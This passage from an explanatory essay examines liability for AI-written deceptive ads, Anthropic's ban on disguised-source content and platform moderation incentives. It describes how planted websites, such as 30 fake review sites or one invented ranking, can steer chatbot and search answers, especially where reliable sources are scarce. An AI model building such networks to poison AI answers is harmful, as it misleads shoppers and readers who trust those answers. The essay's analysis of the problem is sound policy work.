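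A higher price penalizes suspicious advertisers and may deter some of them. But a fraudster with large enough profits can pay it, and the platform then earns more from a suspicious advertisement than from an honest one. According to the same documents, Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Meta said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was too broad.

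### Anthropic's ban on disguised sources

A seller may care less about what shoppers read on a platform than about the answers they get from a chatbot. The seller's agent could set up 30 websites that look like independent review sites, each praising the watch case. A search engine or chatbot searching for opinions would then find 30 apparent sources that agree.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now bans using the company's models to manipulate the sources that search engines or AI systems draw on by "seeding them with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the company published the new version on 8 October 2026 and that it took effect on 12 November.

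The rule applies only if the source is disguised. Thirty fake reviewers would break it even if everything they wrote about the case was true. A seller that publishes the silicone claim on its own website, under its own name, wouldn't break this rule, though it could break the policy's general ban on illegal activity. The policy also prohibits fake reviews and fake accounts, and makes users responsible for what their agents do. An older Anthropic help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, also covers the abuse of enforcement systems by barring the use of agents to report people or content in bulk.

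Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Rijo points out that the previous version of its rules allowed the company to act if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only a suspicion. The lower threshold makes sense for fake networks, because each request may look like ordinary copywriting and the pattern appears only across many requests. But it also makes Anthropic more likely to penalise an agency that writes similar pages for 30 real clients. Warnings and limits, which were added as milder responses, make such mistakes less harmful.

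As the developer, Anthropic can close the seller's account, but it can't take down the websites, and the seller can switch to an open model that nobody monitors. In the United States, the FTC's rule on company-controlled review sites would still apply to the seller whichever model it used.

Some evidence suggests that planted content can get into AI answers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. He used one page rather than a network, but nobody else had written about the question.

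Tests of how often chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, gave conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found disinformation in only 5% of answers (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*). They suggest that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources are scarce. Today's models may behave differently.

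If they are right, the danger is greater for obscure products than for famous ones. Thirty fake reviews might be nearly all a chatbot finds about a little-known watch case, but they would hardly change what it says about the latest iPhone.

### Strict liability and the risk to lawful speech

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was careful and knew nothing about it. The case for holding sellers strictly liable is strong because they choose the agent, profit from the sale, and can check the product more cheaply than anyone else. Section 5 of the FTC Act already comes close, since it doesn't require intent, but the weak penalty for a first violation removes much of the benefit.

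Extending strict liability to developers would give them a reason to reduce fabrication before release, as Wei and colleagues did by penalising unacceptable tactics in training. It would also help buyers when the seller is bankrupt or impossible to find. But a developer can't know what every watch case is made of, and might respond by refusing to write advertisements for small sellers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but only for injury, property damage and loss of data, so it doesn't cover a buyer who merely paid too much for a plastic case.

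For platforms, the main worry is that they would remove too much. Suppose a platform earns 1 unit from keeping a post and pays 10 if the post turns out to be illegal. It then does best to remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being illegal, so it might delete nine lawful posts for each illegal one. If a wrongful removal also costs it 5 units, perhaps because sellers appeal and win, the threshold rises to

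(1 + 5) / (10 + 5) = 40%.

Appeals with real consequences protect speech even when liability is strict. They also make false reports less useful to rivals, because a weak accusation is no longer enough to get a post removed.

Civil liberties groups have raised a more basic objection to letting a government agency judge what AI systems write. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The agency's earlier AI initiatives had largely dealt with false claims about what AI products can do (Inside Privacy, 2026). EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, replied that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough. The ACLU (2026) stressed that AI models serve many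 purposes, only some of which are protected speech.

These objections are much weaker for the silicone claim. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising, and a regulator can determine what a watch case is made of without taking a political view. The objections matter more for the developer, whose model writes advertisements, novels and political arguments with the same parameters. A duty to prevent every false output would affect all of these. A duty to cut off a customer after credible evidence of fake reviews would affect only that customer, and is close to the knowledge test that the FTC already accepts.
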